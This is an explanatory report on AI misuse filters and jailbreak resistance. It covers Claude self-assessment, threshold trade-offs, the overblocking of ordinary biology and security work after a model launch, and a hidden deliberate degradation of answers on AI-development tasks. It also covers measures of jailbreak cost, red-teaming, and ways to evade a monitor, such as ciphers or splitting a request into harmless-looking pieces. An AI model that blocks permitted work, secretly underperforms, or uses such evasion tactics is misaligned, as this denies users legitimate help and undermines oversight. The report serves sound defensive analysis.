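Zhang and colleagues tested self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 by comparing it with a stronger classifier that worked from written instructions. Self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that this classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement between two AI systems, so the test would not reveal any kind of harm that both missed.

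Self-assessment seems to work well on harms that its training didn't cover. 凤凰网 reports that when the team removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, Claude still caught nearly as many of those cases. More capable models also did better. In a test of four model sizes, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, again with 1% false positives. This may have been an easier test than the one on Fable 5, but the trend suggests that self-assessment could improve with each new model. A small separate classifier stays the same until somebody retrains it.

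The classifier performs much worse when it blocks attacks as they happen. 凤凰网 reports that when the researchers used it this way, the attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%. Each block showed attackers which wording had failed, so they could try another. Anthropic therefore runs it after the answer and doesn't tell users the result. Every night, the system groups the flags by organisation, and accounts with several high-priority flags in a day go to the safety team.

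This arrangement also makes false positives easier to tolerate. At a rate of 1%, self-assessment would wrongly flag about 10,000 of the hypothetical service's million exchanges, far too many for staff to read. But staff can concentrate on accounts with many urgent flags, since an account is much less likely to get many of these by mistake.

Since June, self-assessment has found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. According to 凤凰网, one business customer accounted for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September, self-assessment led Anthropic to a group that was using Claude Code to automate romance scams. These cases show that detection after the fact is worthwhile, but also that a lot of misuse can happen before anyone intervenes.

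Self-assessment gives Claude the full context of the conversation, including long exchanges that a small classifier might misunderstand. However, O’Shei (2026) argues in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* that a jailbreak that has persuaded the model to answer may also mislead it when it assesses the conversation a moment later. A small separate classifier may understand less, but it is more independent because it didn't take part in the conversation.

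The 78% figure doesn't settle this objection. The flagged conversations can include ones in which Claude refused, and a request that a model has just refused should be easy for it to report as harmful. Cases in which Claude complied are harder, and its success rate there could be lower. Self-assessment also found misuse that other tools had missed, which is better evidence in its favour because it shows that its mistakes sometimes differ from theirs.

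Claude may also copy the blind spots of the stronger model that teaches it, which limits what it can learn. 凤凰网 points out that a future model able to deceive its users could also write false reports about itself. O'Shei expects companies to use self-assessment for subtle misuse spread over many messages, and to keep fixed external controls that nothing the model says can override.

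## Harmless requests blocked by cautious filters

Lowering a classifier's threshold reduces misses but increases false positives. Anthropic accepted an unusually large number of false positives when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and the drawbacks for users became clear over the following months.

### What a lower threshold costs

In the hypothetical service with 1,000,000 exchanges, 100 of them harmful, the filter missed 5 harmful exchanges and wrongly blocked about 5,000 harmless ones. Suppose that the threshold was 0.7, and that the company also tries three others:

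| Threshold | Harmful exchanges missed | Harmless exchanges blocked | Extra wrongful blocks for each extra harmful exchange caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 500 | – |
| 0.7 | 5 | 5,000 | 300 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 60,000 | 40,000 |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern is typical. A good classifier gives most harmful texts high scores, so as the threshold falls, a growing share of the newly blocked texts are harmless.

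Lowering the threshold makes sense only while one harmful answer does more damage than the wrongful blocks needed to stop it. A company that considered a miss as bad as 10,000 wrongful blocks would choose 0.5 from this table. If blocked requests fall back to a weaker model, each wrongful block does less harm, so the company can accept more of them.

### The safety margin

A strict filter also leaves some room for error when people disguise their requests. For this reason, Anthropic's classifiers block some requests that are probably benign, which the company calls the safety margin.

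Suppose the requests a company wants to stop score at least 0.7 when plainly worded, and its filter blocks everything above 0.3. A jailbreak that lowers scores by 0.2 would bring a dangerous request from 0.75 to 0.55, which the filter would still block. The same jailbreak would get a request that originally scored 0.4 past the filter, but that request was probably harmless.

Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it unlocks only harmless requests that cautious filters block. A more serious jailbreak unlocks a specific harmful behaviour, and universal jailbreaks are the most serious. By the end of June, the company considered all the reported jailbreaks of Fable 5 minor, including the Amazon bypass that preceded the model's withdrawal.

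The margin should work well against small disguises, but it helps much less against a cipher that the classifier can't read, because the score may fall from nearly 1 to nearly 0. The margin also blocks requests from people whose ordinary work most resembles an attack, because those requests score just below the dangerous ones.

### Fable 5's launch filters

Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much larger safety margin than any earlier model. Its classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). In Anthropic's own apps, flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

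The biggest change was in biology. Anthropic's classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons, but Fable 5 passed most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. The company was worried about well-resourced attackers and how much more the new model could do. In one test, the less restricted Mythos 5 predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Gene therapy researchers need this skill, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

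Anthropic knew that such a broad filter would frustrate people with legitimate questions. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to delay Fable 5 for weeks or months while the company developed a more precise classifier. Releasing the model with the broad filter gave people outside the blocked fields earlier access, but it also blocked legitimate questions from people working in those fields.

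Some blocks were hard to defend under any policy. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 the day after the launch, but got a normal response within days. An independent test by seconds0 found that the filter blocked questions from high-school biology, college chemistry and college medicine, including one about which senses detect chemicals. In that test, Claude Code returned an error instead of falling back to another model.

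Falling back to Opus 4.8 does little damage on a question this simple, because that model can explain protein well. The loss is greater on difficult work, which is the main reason to use the stronger model.

### Benchmarks that nobody could run properly

Independent evaluators had trouble telling which model they were testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that Claude Code recorded each switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log, so evaluators had to search the logs to see which model had answered. Developers who used Fable 5 through the API got a refusal unless they had enabled fallback to Opus 4.8. Evaluators could count those refusals as failures or let Opus 4.8 answer and publish a score that combined the two models' results.

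Vals AI, a company that tests models, ran Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. With blocked questions falling back to Opus 4.8, the score was 93.18%, the second-best result. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56%, in 94th place. The gap of almost 38 percentage points consists of blocked questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly, so the filter must have blocked more than a third of the test.

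On Vals AI's overall index, the same change in scoring lowered the result only from 75.14% to 74.92%. Artificial Analysis, another independent tester, found that Fable 5 fell back on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. Even with those answers included, the model ranked first, but it scored only 3.5% higher than Opus 4.8.

Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long projects. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 completed by itself and 17.6% on tasks that the filter diverted to Opus 4.8. Part of this difference may come from the tasks themselves, because the filter tended to divert scientific ones.

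The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of reasoning tests, skipped its verified evaluation because Anthropic's 30-day data retention would have exposed the foundation's private questions.

### Why an average rate can mislead

The launch figure of under 5% is compatible with a filter that makes the model useless to some of its customers. Suppose a service has 1,000 users with equally many sessions. Thirty of them work in biology or computer security, and the filter interrupts 90% of their sessions. It interrupts 2% of everyone else's. The average is:

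(30 × 0.90 + 970 × 0.02) / 1,000 = 4.64%

The company can truthfully report a rate below 5% even though the biologists and security engineers can barely use the product. Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions, which suggests that the real distribution was at least this uneven.

The average can also fall without any change to the filter. If the thirty specialists give up and leave, the rate in this example drops to 2%. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

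A rate per session is also hard to compare with a rate per request. A programmer may send hundreds of requests in one session, and a single block can interrupt the work. If each session has an independent 5% chance of an interruption, someone with 20 sessions a week has about a 64% chance of at least one interruption that week. None of these rates is a false-positive rate, because they include requests that Anthropic had good reason to block. The company would have to publish the share of blocks that were mistakes, preferably by profession or subject, for readers to know how much of the burden was unnecessary.

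### A safeguard that users could not see

Users could find out when Opus 4.8 had answered a question about biology, but another safeguard gave them no notice. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes a paragraph about it in Fable 5's 319-page system card, the document in which Anthropic sets out its safety tests. When Fable 5 detected work on developing advanced AI models, such as building training infrastructure, it would still answer, but Anthropic would deliberately limit how useful the answer was. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

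That is a small share, but because the restriction was hidden, no AI researcher could be sure of being unaffected. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the restriction "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought it strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own AI research while sabotaging other people's. Critics also worried that academic researchers could not reliably measure a model whose performance might be deliberately limited.

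Another disadvantage of hidden safeguards is that users can't report false positives they don't know about. A programmer who receives a poor answer may blame the model or their own question, so the company loses one of its main sources of information about the filter's mistakes.

Anthropic gave in the day after the launch. A spokesperson apologized and told Fortune that the company had made "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and developers would receive a reason for each refusal. The programmer Simon Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

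Visible blocks make a filter easier to attack because they show which wordings have failed. Anthropic keeps Claude's self-assessments from users for the same reason, but those don't change the answer. A company that announces its blocks may need to block more broadly to get the same protection, which would stop more harmless requests. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers. Announcing blocks is probably still better for most users, because someone who knows about a block can use another tool.

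### The looser filters of August and September

A company can reduce wrongful blocks by making its classifier better at distinguishing harmless requests from harmful ones, by raising the blocking threshold and letting more harmful requests through, or by changing its policy to allow something it used to forbid. All three lower the number of blocks, so readers can't tell from that number alone which one the company chose.

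On 7 August 2026, Anthropic introduced a new biology classifier for Fable 5. It had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. People could now use Fable 5 to interpret lab results, understand symptoms or study biology, and health professionals could get more help with clinical work.

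The remaining blocks heavily affected researchers. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design went to Opus 5, which had replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback for biology. Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. It argued that good and bad uses are often hard to separate in these fields. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

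Anthropic changed the cybersecurity filter with Fable 5.1, released on 1 September. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard’* reports a 60% reduction in false positives. Axios describes the same improvement more cautiously, as roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users. These measures differ because interventions can include correct blocks as well as false positives.

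Part of the reduction came from a policy change. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 explains that the model is now allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user, but still not in compiled programs. Anthropic reasons that defenders normally have their own source code, while attackers often have only the compiled version.

The classifier also blocked significantly less ordinary defensive work, such as fixing known flaws and responding to break-ins. Anthropic measured this on samples of real traffic that a language model had graded as purely defensive. Fable 5.1 still blocked more of this work than Opus 5, because Anthropic had given Fable 5.1, the more capable model, a wider safety margin.

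The filters have not loosened steadily since then. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released later in September, describes a "temporarily wider safety margin" for cybersecurity and the same expanded biology safeguards as on the Fable models. Harmful content that the filters miss could do more damage as new models become more capable, so the company has a reason to start cautiously again with each one.

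### Whether more harmful answers got through

There is little published evidence on biology. Anthropic checked that the August classifier would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement did not include a miss rate. An 85% reduction in fallbacks could leave the number of misses unchanged if the old classifier was mostly blocking homework, but outsiders cannot check this without miss rates from before and after the update.

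Anthropic published more about cybersecurity, where Fable 5.1's classifiers got the maximum score on a test of how many harmful examples they caught. This is reassuring about plainly harmful requests, but a maximum score can't show small differences between filters. Anthropic also ran an automated attacker that could make 400 calls to the model, see which ones the filter blocked, and go back to try another approach. Fable 5.1 resisted it about as well as Fable 5 had.

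External tests produced similar results. The security company Gray Swan used an automated attacker to seek information on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use subjects, and it got useful answers on two of the dual-use ones. In another test on 24 pieces of vulnerable code, the attacker got Fable 5.1 to identify the flaws and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrated them, but never to produce a working exploit.

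Anthropic doesn't count those flaws and demonstrations as misses, because its current policy permits them. Yet they closely resemble what Amazon's researchers obtained in June, which led to a government order and a new classifier. This supports Anthropic's claim that the June bypass reached only into the safety margin. It also means that comparing miss rates from June and September requires applying the same policy to both.

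There is no published sign that misses rose under the September filter, at least by Anthropic's own definition. It is still unclear whether they rose under the August biology update.

### Verified access for professionals

Because a filter usually can't identify the user, verified-access programmes check users separately and apply looser filters to those they approve. If harmful requests are much rarer among verified professionals than among the public, a company can set a higher threshold for blocking their requests and still expect to miss few harmful ones.

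Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives vetted researchers access to models with fewer restrictions on biology, and its Cyber Verification Program does the same for security work. Direct access to Mythos 5.1, the less restricted version of Fable 5.1, requires vetting. A company can also offer a model's capabilities through a narrower product. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Mythos 5 was available by August through Claude Security, which scans customers' code for flaws and suggests fixes for a person to review. Claude Security moved to Mythos 5.1 in September.

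Exemption programmes suit large organisations better than an engineer with an urgent problem. techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an angry blog post by a product engineer, describes asking Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in their own product. Claude found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, but the safeguards stopped it from making the change. Applying for an exemption would have meant waiting several business days, giving up any exemption from data retention and submitting an identity document, with no guarantee of approval. The engineer instead used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, which confirmed the flaw and helped to fix it.

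The post's main argument is that criminals don't apply for permission, because they can use open models without safeguards. This objection is strong when an open model is good enough, as it evidently was here. Blocking the request inconvenienced a defender and would not have stopped an attacker. The objection is weaker for tasks that only the most capable models can do, since an attacker has no open equivalent to switch to. But the filter has to separate those tasks from routine ones, and the engineer's experience suggests it often fails to.

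Providers that loosen filters for verified users still need some monitoring, because a verified employee can turn malicious and someone can steal a verified account. Strict checks reduce these risks but exclude more legitimate users, especially people without an employer to vouch for them. Deciding whom to approve therefore involves the same trade-off between wrongful blocks and misses as filtering does.

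### Measures of overblocking

A common way to measure overblocking is to send a model harmless requests that sound dangerous. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page describes one such test, with 450 prompts that pair harmless requests with similar-looking unsafe ones. The lab lists the test as saturated, meaning the best models now score too close to the maximum to tell apart.

Such tests can also leave out the filter. In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model refused 0% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects. But the company ran this test without the extra safeguards it uses in production, so the result measures the model's trained refusals. It doesn't show how often the classifier interrupts harmless work, such as a security engineer's.

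The same tests show a trade-off in the model's own behaviour. With the written safety instructions that Anthropic adds on the Claude.ai website, Fable 5.1 handled 99.53% of harmful requests safely, compared with 94.67% without them, but its refusals of harmless requests rose from 0% to 0.34%. This is a good trade-off for a general chatbot, though the harmless requests in the tests may be easier than those specialists send.

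Comparisons between developers need to count both harmful requests that filters allow and harmless requests that they block. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, ranks models by how much it costs to jailbreak them. Fable 5 held up in that test, but a filter that blocked all biology requests could too.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a broader measure, the Safety Index, on 1 December. The index combines five evaluations and covers models from many developers. For each type of harm, it averages the rate at which a model refuses harmful requests and the rate at which it answers harmless ones, with more weight on the refusal rate. A model that refused everything would therefore lose points for not answering harmless requests.

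The index tests commercial models through their developers' own services, where filters may be running, and open-weight models without any separate filter. This is realistic, since an attacker could run an open model that way, but it means some scores are for whole products and others are for bare models. Artificial Analysis also limited the first version to harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, so a developer could score well and still block much of a virologist's or security engineer's ordinary work.

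## How filters hold up under attack and where none runs

Two companies might test the filters on their homework chatbots with the same 1,000 known jailbreaks. The first filter blocks 990, and each of the ten it misses reveals the answer to a single exam question. The second blocks 999, but the one it misses works on every exam. The second filter becomes useless once pupils share that jailbreak, even though its company can advertise the better score.

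A company can also train its filter against a fixed list of attacks. This raises the filter's score on that list, whether or not the filter has become harder for a new attacker to beat.

### What a fixed test leaves out

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes both a fixed test and an adaptive one. For the fixed test, OpenAI used programs to write jailbreaks against its earlier models and collected a set of difficult ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, refused 5.8% of the prompts about high-risk biology, and Astra refused 97.3%. Some of that gap is probably real progress, but the prompts came from attacks on older models, so those models were bound to do badly, and none of the prompts targeted Astra. As a precaution, OpenAI drew half of them from an attack program that it had not used in Astra's training.

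In the adaptive test, the attacking program reads each reply and changes its approach over several messages. OpenAI allows it n attacks and counts the model as successful only if all n fail. A model that resists 98 attacks out of 100 scores 98% on a fixed list but fails this test when n is 100. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too, against attackers quite different from the ones in its training.

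Both tests ran without the filters that OpenAI uses in its products, so they measure only the model's trained refusals. But fixed tests of filters have the same problem. In 2025, researchers found that many published defences failed once attackers adapted to them.

A model can also get a high score by refusing too much. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra with its safeguards switched on. According to OpenAI, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio wanted it to refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of the harmless requests, compared with 1% for Sol. Whether that is an improvement depends on how dangerous the extra refused requests were. In its earlier test, SecureBio noted that Sol's answers varied a lot in risk.

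### Expert hours to a first universal jailbreak

A more informative measure is how long a skilled attacker needs to find a universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has its experts attack AI systems and records how long they take. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the experts found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested. The answers they obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

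Jailbreaking now takes much longer, at least for some systems. AISI compared two leading models released six months apart, using requests for help with biological weapons. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than 7 hours and required a new jailbreak. AISI links such progress to extra layers of protection, including classifiers that run while the model answers, and to companies finding and fixing universal jailbreaks faster. It does not estimate how much each contributed.

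Seven hours is about one working day, which would not deter a determined group. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer, but a novice could also get a finished jailbreak from somebody else. The figure covers only the time to find the first jailbreak, so the protection this delay provides depends partly on how soon the company notices the jailbreak and patches it.

AISI also cautions that a model that complies may not provide dangerous help, since its answer may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use. Cunningham and colleagues found that some disguises made Claude Opus 4's answers much worse. A good test therefore has to check the quality of the answers as well as whether the model gave any.

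Protection was very uneven across subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by an AISI researcher, Davies (2025) reports that jailbreaking took about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. AISI's explanations are that some classifiers cover only one subject, and that a company can block a subject more strictly when few people have a harmless reason to ask about it. Even within a subject, models answered some harmful requests without any jailbreak. Readers can infer almost nothing about protection against fraud or malicious software from a company's best time for biology.

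More capable models were not reliably harder to break. When AISI compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance in a public attack competition, the scores accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The effort a company put into its defences seemed to matter much more.

If testers give up after 40 hours without success, we know only that success would have taken longer than 40 hours. One expert's time on one model can also depend on luck, so the 40-fold increase between the two models is a rough figure.

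In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automating the search replaces some expert work with computing time, so expert hours become harder to interpret and the cost in money becomes the better measure of an attack's difficulty.

### The price of breaking four models

FAR.AI measured that cost in July 2026. Its researchers broke known jailbreaks into building blocks, wrote a toolkit that recombines them automatically, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models under identical conditions. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

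*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, one that works across every subject, at $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5, or $24 for cyberattacks alone. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also broke for less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that an attacker using its toolkit would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find one, at least 240 times the cost for Grok 4.5.

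GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8% of the high-risk biology prompts in OpenAI's fixed test. This is compatible with FAR.AI's result because OpenAI chose prompts meant to defeat its earlier models and ran them without its filters, while FAR.AI set out to test the full set of safeguards. Either number alone would give a badly mistaken idea of how well protected the model was.

The dollar figures are for an attacker who runs the toolkit without much skill. For some models, experts found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI also deliberately left some attacks out of the test, and $14,000 is not much for a criminal group or a government. So the figures are better for comparing models than for deciding whether any of them is safe.

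An attacker can also choose which model to attack. If Grok 4.5 is good enough for the task, they can avoid Fable 5, which costs hundreds of times as much to break. FAR.AI argues that companies could close much of the gap with existing methods, since every weakness it found belonged to a known class of attack that other companies already defend against.

### Bug bounties and automated attacks

Companies look for jailbreaks in their own systems by red-teaming, or authorised attempts to defeat a safeguard. Some do this through bug bounties, which pay outsiders for each success. A bounty attracts people with very different ideas, and the company pays little if nobody finds anything. But a month without reports may mean that the filter is strong or that the reward is too small to interest the best attackers. A person who finds a valuable jailbreak can also keep it or sell it instead of reporting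 it.

Programs can also search for jailbreaks. A program can rerun thousands of old attacks after each patch, which would be tedious for a human tester, and it can keep searching after release. But it may mostly find variations on techniques it already uses.

Before releasing the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours, measured in Nvidia A100 equivalents, on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. That is about 80 years of computation on a single chip. For Astra, OpenAI estimated 200,000 hours for one part of the search, but this counts only the computation by the model under attack, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

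GPU-hours measure effort, and a long search with a poor method can miss jailbreaks that a better method would find quickly. OpenAI's programs had a large advantage over real attackers because they could read the model's private reasoning and the internal rules that its safeguards apply, which let them see why an attack had failed and adjust the next one. The programs found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop software exploits, and OpenAI then added protections against those jailbreaks.

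Four private red-teaming organisations also attacked Astra, using both people and programs. OpenAI told them at which stage the safeguards had blocked each attempt. A successful jailbreak had to unlock something the rules forbid and leave the model still working well. None of the organisations found one.

This does not show that programs are better attackers than people, because the outside testers faced a stricter definition of success and OpenAI may already have fixed the easier problems by the time they started. Anthropic's experience suggests that the two methods work best together, since outside experts with automated tools found universal jailbreaks in one of its cascades where paid bounty hunters had found none.

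Either method is useful only if somebody acts on the results. If a company pays for jailbreaks but takes months to patch them, it learns where its filter is weak but leaves it open to attack in the meantime. In a report on its safeguards for more capable models, Anthropic lists a rapid-response programme alongside a bug bounty, as well as classifiers, later monitoring, access controls and threat intelligence.

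### A severity score for jailbreaks

The cost of finding a jailbreak doesn't show how much harm it could do. When Amazon's researchers bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic and the US government had no common scale for judging how serious that was. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. In the first proposal, Anthropic would score each jailbreak on four criteria:

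| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools, including weaker models, can already do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | It works for a few narrow tasks | It works for many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works with one prompt, on the first or second try |
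| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already widely known online |

The first two criteria measure what an attacker gains, and the other two measure how quickly the jailbreak could become a practical problem. A jailbreak that gets a homework chatbot to reveal one answer from last week's quiz would score low on the first two even if every pupil knew about it. Under the proposal, the Amazon bypass would also score low on capability gain if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same tasks.

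Some of these scores will go out of date quickly. Discoverability jumps when somebody posts the jailbreak on a forum, and capability gain falls as other models catch up, so a company would have to score the same jailbreak more than once.

Anthropic's proposal has no formula for combining the four scores, and averaging them would be a poor choice. A jailbreak that helps experts build a new weapon but takes great skill to find and use would get two high scores and two low ones. Its average would be moderate, even though a well-funded group might find it and could do enormous damage with it. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using against power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms the severity.

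A company scoring its own popular product has a reason to prefer low scores, so the scale will be more convincing if outsiders apply it too. Anthropic reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, considered Fable 5's safeguards "extraordinarily strong". A shared scale would make it easier to compare such verdicts across companies' models.

### 133 million exchanges without a biology filter

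These measurements all concern filters that are running. If a filter catches 95% of harmful answers but runs on only 90% of the traffic, it catches about 85.5% overall, assuming harmful answers are equally common in filtered and unfiltered traffic. An attacker who knows which traffic is unfiltered can avoid the filter entirely by sending every request through that part.

*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a gap of this kind, which Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. The company first released models with blocking classifiers for biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 it did not run those classifiers on any traffic through the platforms it uses to collect human feedback on its models. Roughly 50,000 people with access to the platforms produced around 133 million exchanges over the 11 months.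 Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models rather than only rate a fixed set of answers.

The cause was a software setting that Anthropic had intended only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody received a list of suspicious exchanges to review. A company can manage with a broken filter for a while if it still records what the filter would have flagged. Without those records, Anthropic could find misuse later only by going back to the raw transcripts.

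Anthropic had left the vetting of these people to outside vendors. Many had no screening that could have stopped even attackers in the category Anthropic calls CB-1, and the company concedes that somebody seeking such a weapon could probably have got a job with one of them. A red-teaming role would have been enough, and would also have given that person a good excuse for asking dangerous questions.

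Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent during the period and flag harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the other 440 came from red-teaming.

So few unexplained transcripts among so many exchanges suggest that large-scale open misuse did not occur. They are weaker evidence against misuse by a careful attacker. The review was itself a classifier with an unknown miss rate, and it looked for recognisably harmful messages. An attacker who split the work into innocent-looking questions might have left nothing for it to flag.

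thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the report moderately reassuring overall, on the assumption that Anthropic had not left out the worst, because the company disclosed alarming things that it did not have to. The disclosure also shows how little outsiders can learn from a filter's test results alone. During those 11 months, anyone reading Anthropic's published error rates would have had no way of knowing that the filter was off for 50,000 people.

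### Open-weight models

Whoever runs an open-weight model decides whether to use a filter. A company that builds a chatbot on such a model can add a guard model such as Llama Guard, which protects its customers much as a filter on a commercial model does. But this doesn't restrain someone who downloads the model and runs it at home without a filter.

The model's trained refusals are not much of an obstacle either, because people can remove them cheaply with basic techniques, according to AISI. Davies says open-weight systems are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. The developer also can't patch copies that people have already downloaded, so those copies don't get the cycle of reports, patches and retraining that protects a commercial chatbot.

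This limits what the filters on commercial models can achieve, because open models are not far behind closed ones. In July 2026, AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

AISI argues that a filter on the strongest models can still provide time to prepare, which it calls an adaptation buffer. While only well-guarded models have a dangerous ability, software companies can use the same ability to find and fix flaws, and governments can prepare. If open models catch up in about half a year, the buffer lasts only that long. Fixing a flaw in a web browser may take days, but replacing a power station's control systems takes far longer.

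### Removing dangerous material from training data

Anyone can run an open-weight model without an output filter, so some researchers have tried filtering the training data instead. A model trained to refuse still has the dangerous knowledge, and further training can expose it again. If the model never learned the material, removing its refusals doesn't reveal it.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) is the best-known test of this idea. The team trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and removed text related to biological threats from the training data for some of them. According to the University of Oxford, the filter combined keyword lists with a classifier trained to detect high-risk content, and it removed 8% to 9% of the data. The team compared the models trained on filtered data with models trained on all the data and with models that had existing kinds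 of safety training.

EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* explains that an attacker can train an open model directly on dangerous texts as well as train away its refusals. To try to restore the missing knowledge, the researchers trained their filtered models further on 300 million tokens (roughly 2,000 books' worth) of papers that experts had labelled as relevant to biological risk. The filtered models still resisted this attack after 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by existing methods applied after the initial training.

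The researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects, even though they had removed a good deal of harmless text. False positives do less harm here than in an output filter, where each one denies a user an answer. A data filter's false positive removes one document from a huge collection, and other documents probably cover most of the same ground. Developers can therefore set a much lower threshold for removing text. EleutherAI expects that better filters could remove far less of it.

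In the same experiments, the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. Many people now run models that search the web, so gaps in a model's knowledge matter less than they would if the model worked alone. The team concluded that data filtering needs to be combined with other defences. They found that it worked well with circuit-breaking, a training method that disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts on harmful content. Their attempts to add protection by training on synthetic documents failed.

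The models were also small, with 6.9 billion parameters. They may have been unable to work out missing facts, but a much more capable model might reconstruct some of them from ordinary biology. The tests covered knowledge that serves as a proxy for the ability to build a weapon, so they don't directly measure how much help an attacker would get. The protection also may not carry over from language models to other kinds of model. In October 2026, AISI reported that data filtering in open-weight protein models was effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against further training.

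### Subjects that are hard to remove

Removing training data can make a model less dangerous than it would have been but still more dangerous than its predecessor. Suppose that removing material about cyberattacks from a new model's training data lowers its score on a hacking test from 80% to 70%, but the developer's previous model scored 40%.

In this invented case, the removal increases the share of tasks the model fails by half, from 20% to 30%. But the model still scores 30 percentage points higher than the older one, compared with 40 points higher without the removal. An attacker who switches from the old model to the new one therefore still gets three quarters of the gain that the unfiltered version would have given them.

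The effect of data removal probably depends a lot on the subject. Much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon is specialised, and a developer can try to find and remove the documents that contain it. Breaking into a computer depends largely on understanding how software works, which a model learns from ordinary programming text. A developer could not remove all of that text and still sell a model that writes good code.

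Data removal also treats every user alike. A company with a filter can loosen it for a verified virologist, or correct a bad rule within days. If the knowledge is missing from the model, the virologist can't get it unless they supply it or the company trains another version. Restoring data removed by mistake, or removing data the developers overlooked, may mean repeating the most expensive part of building the model. A company that keeps its model on its own servers will usually find a classifier easier to adjust. The developer of an open-weight model can't adjust one after release, so removing even some of the harmful knowledge may be worthwhile.
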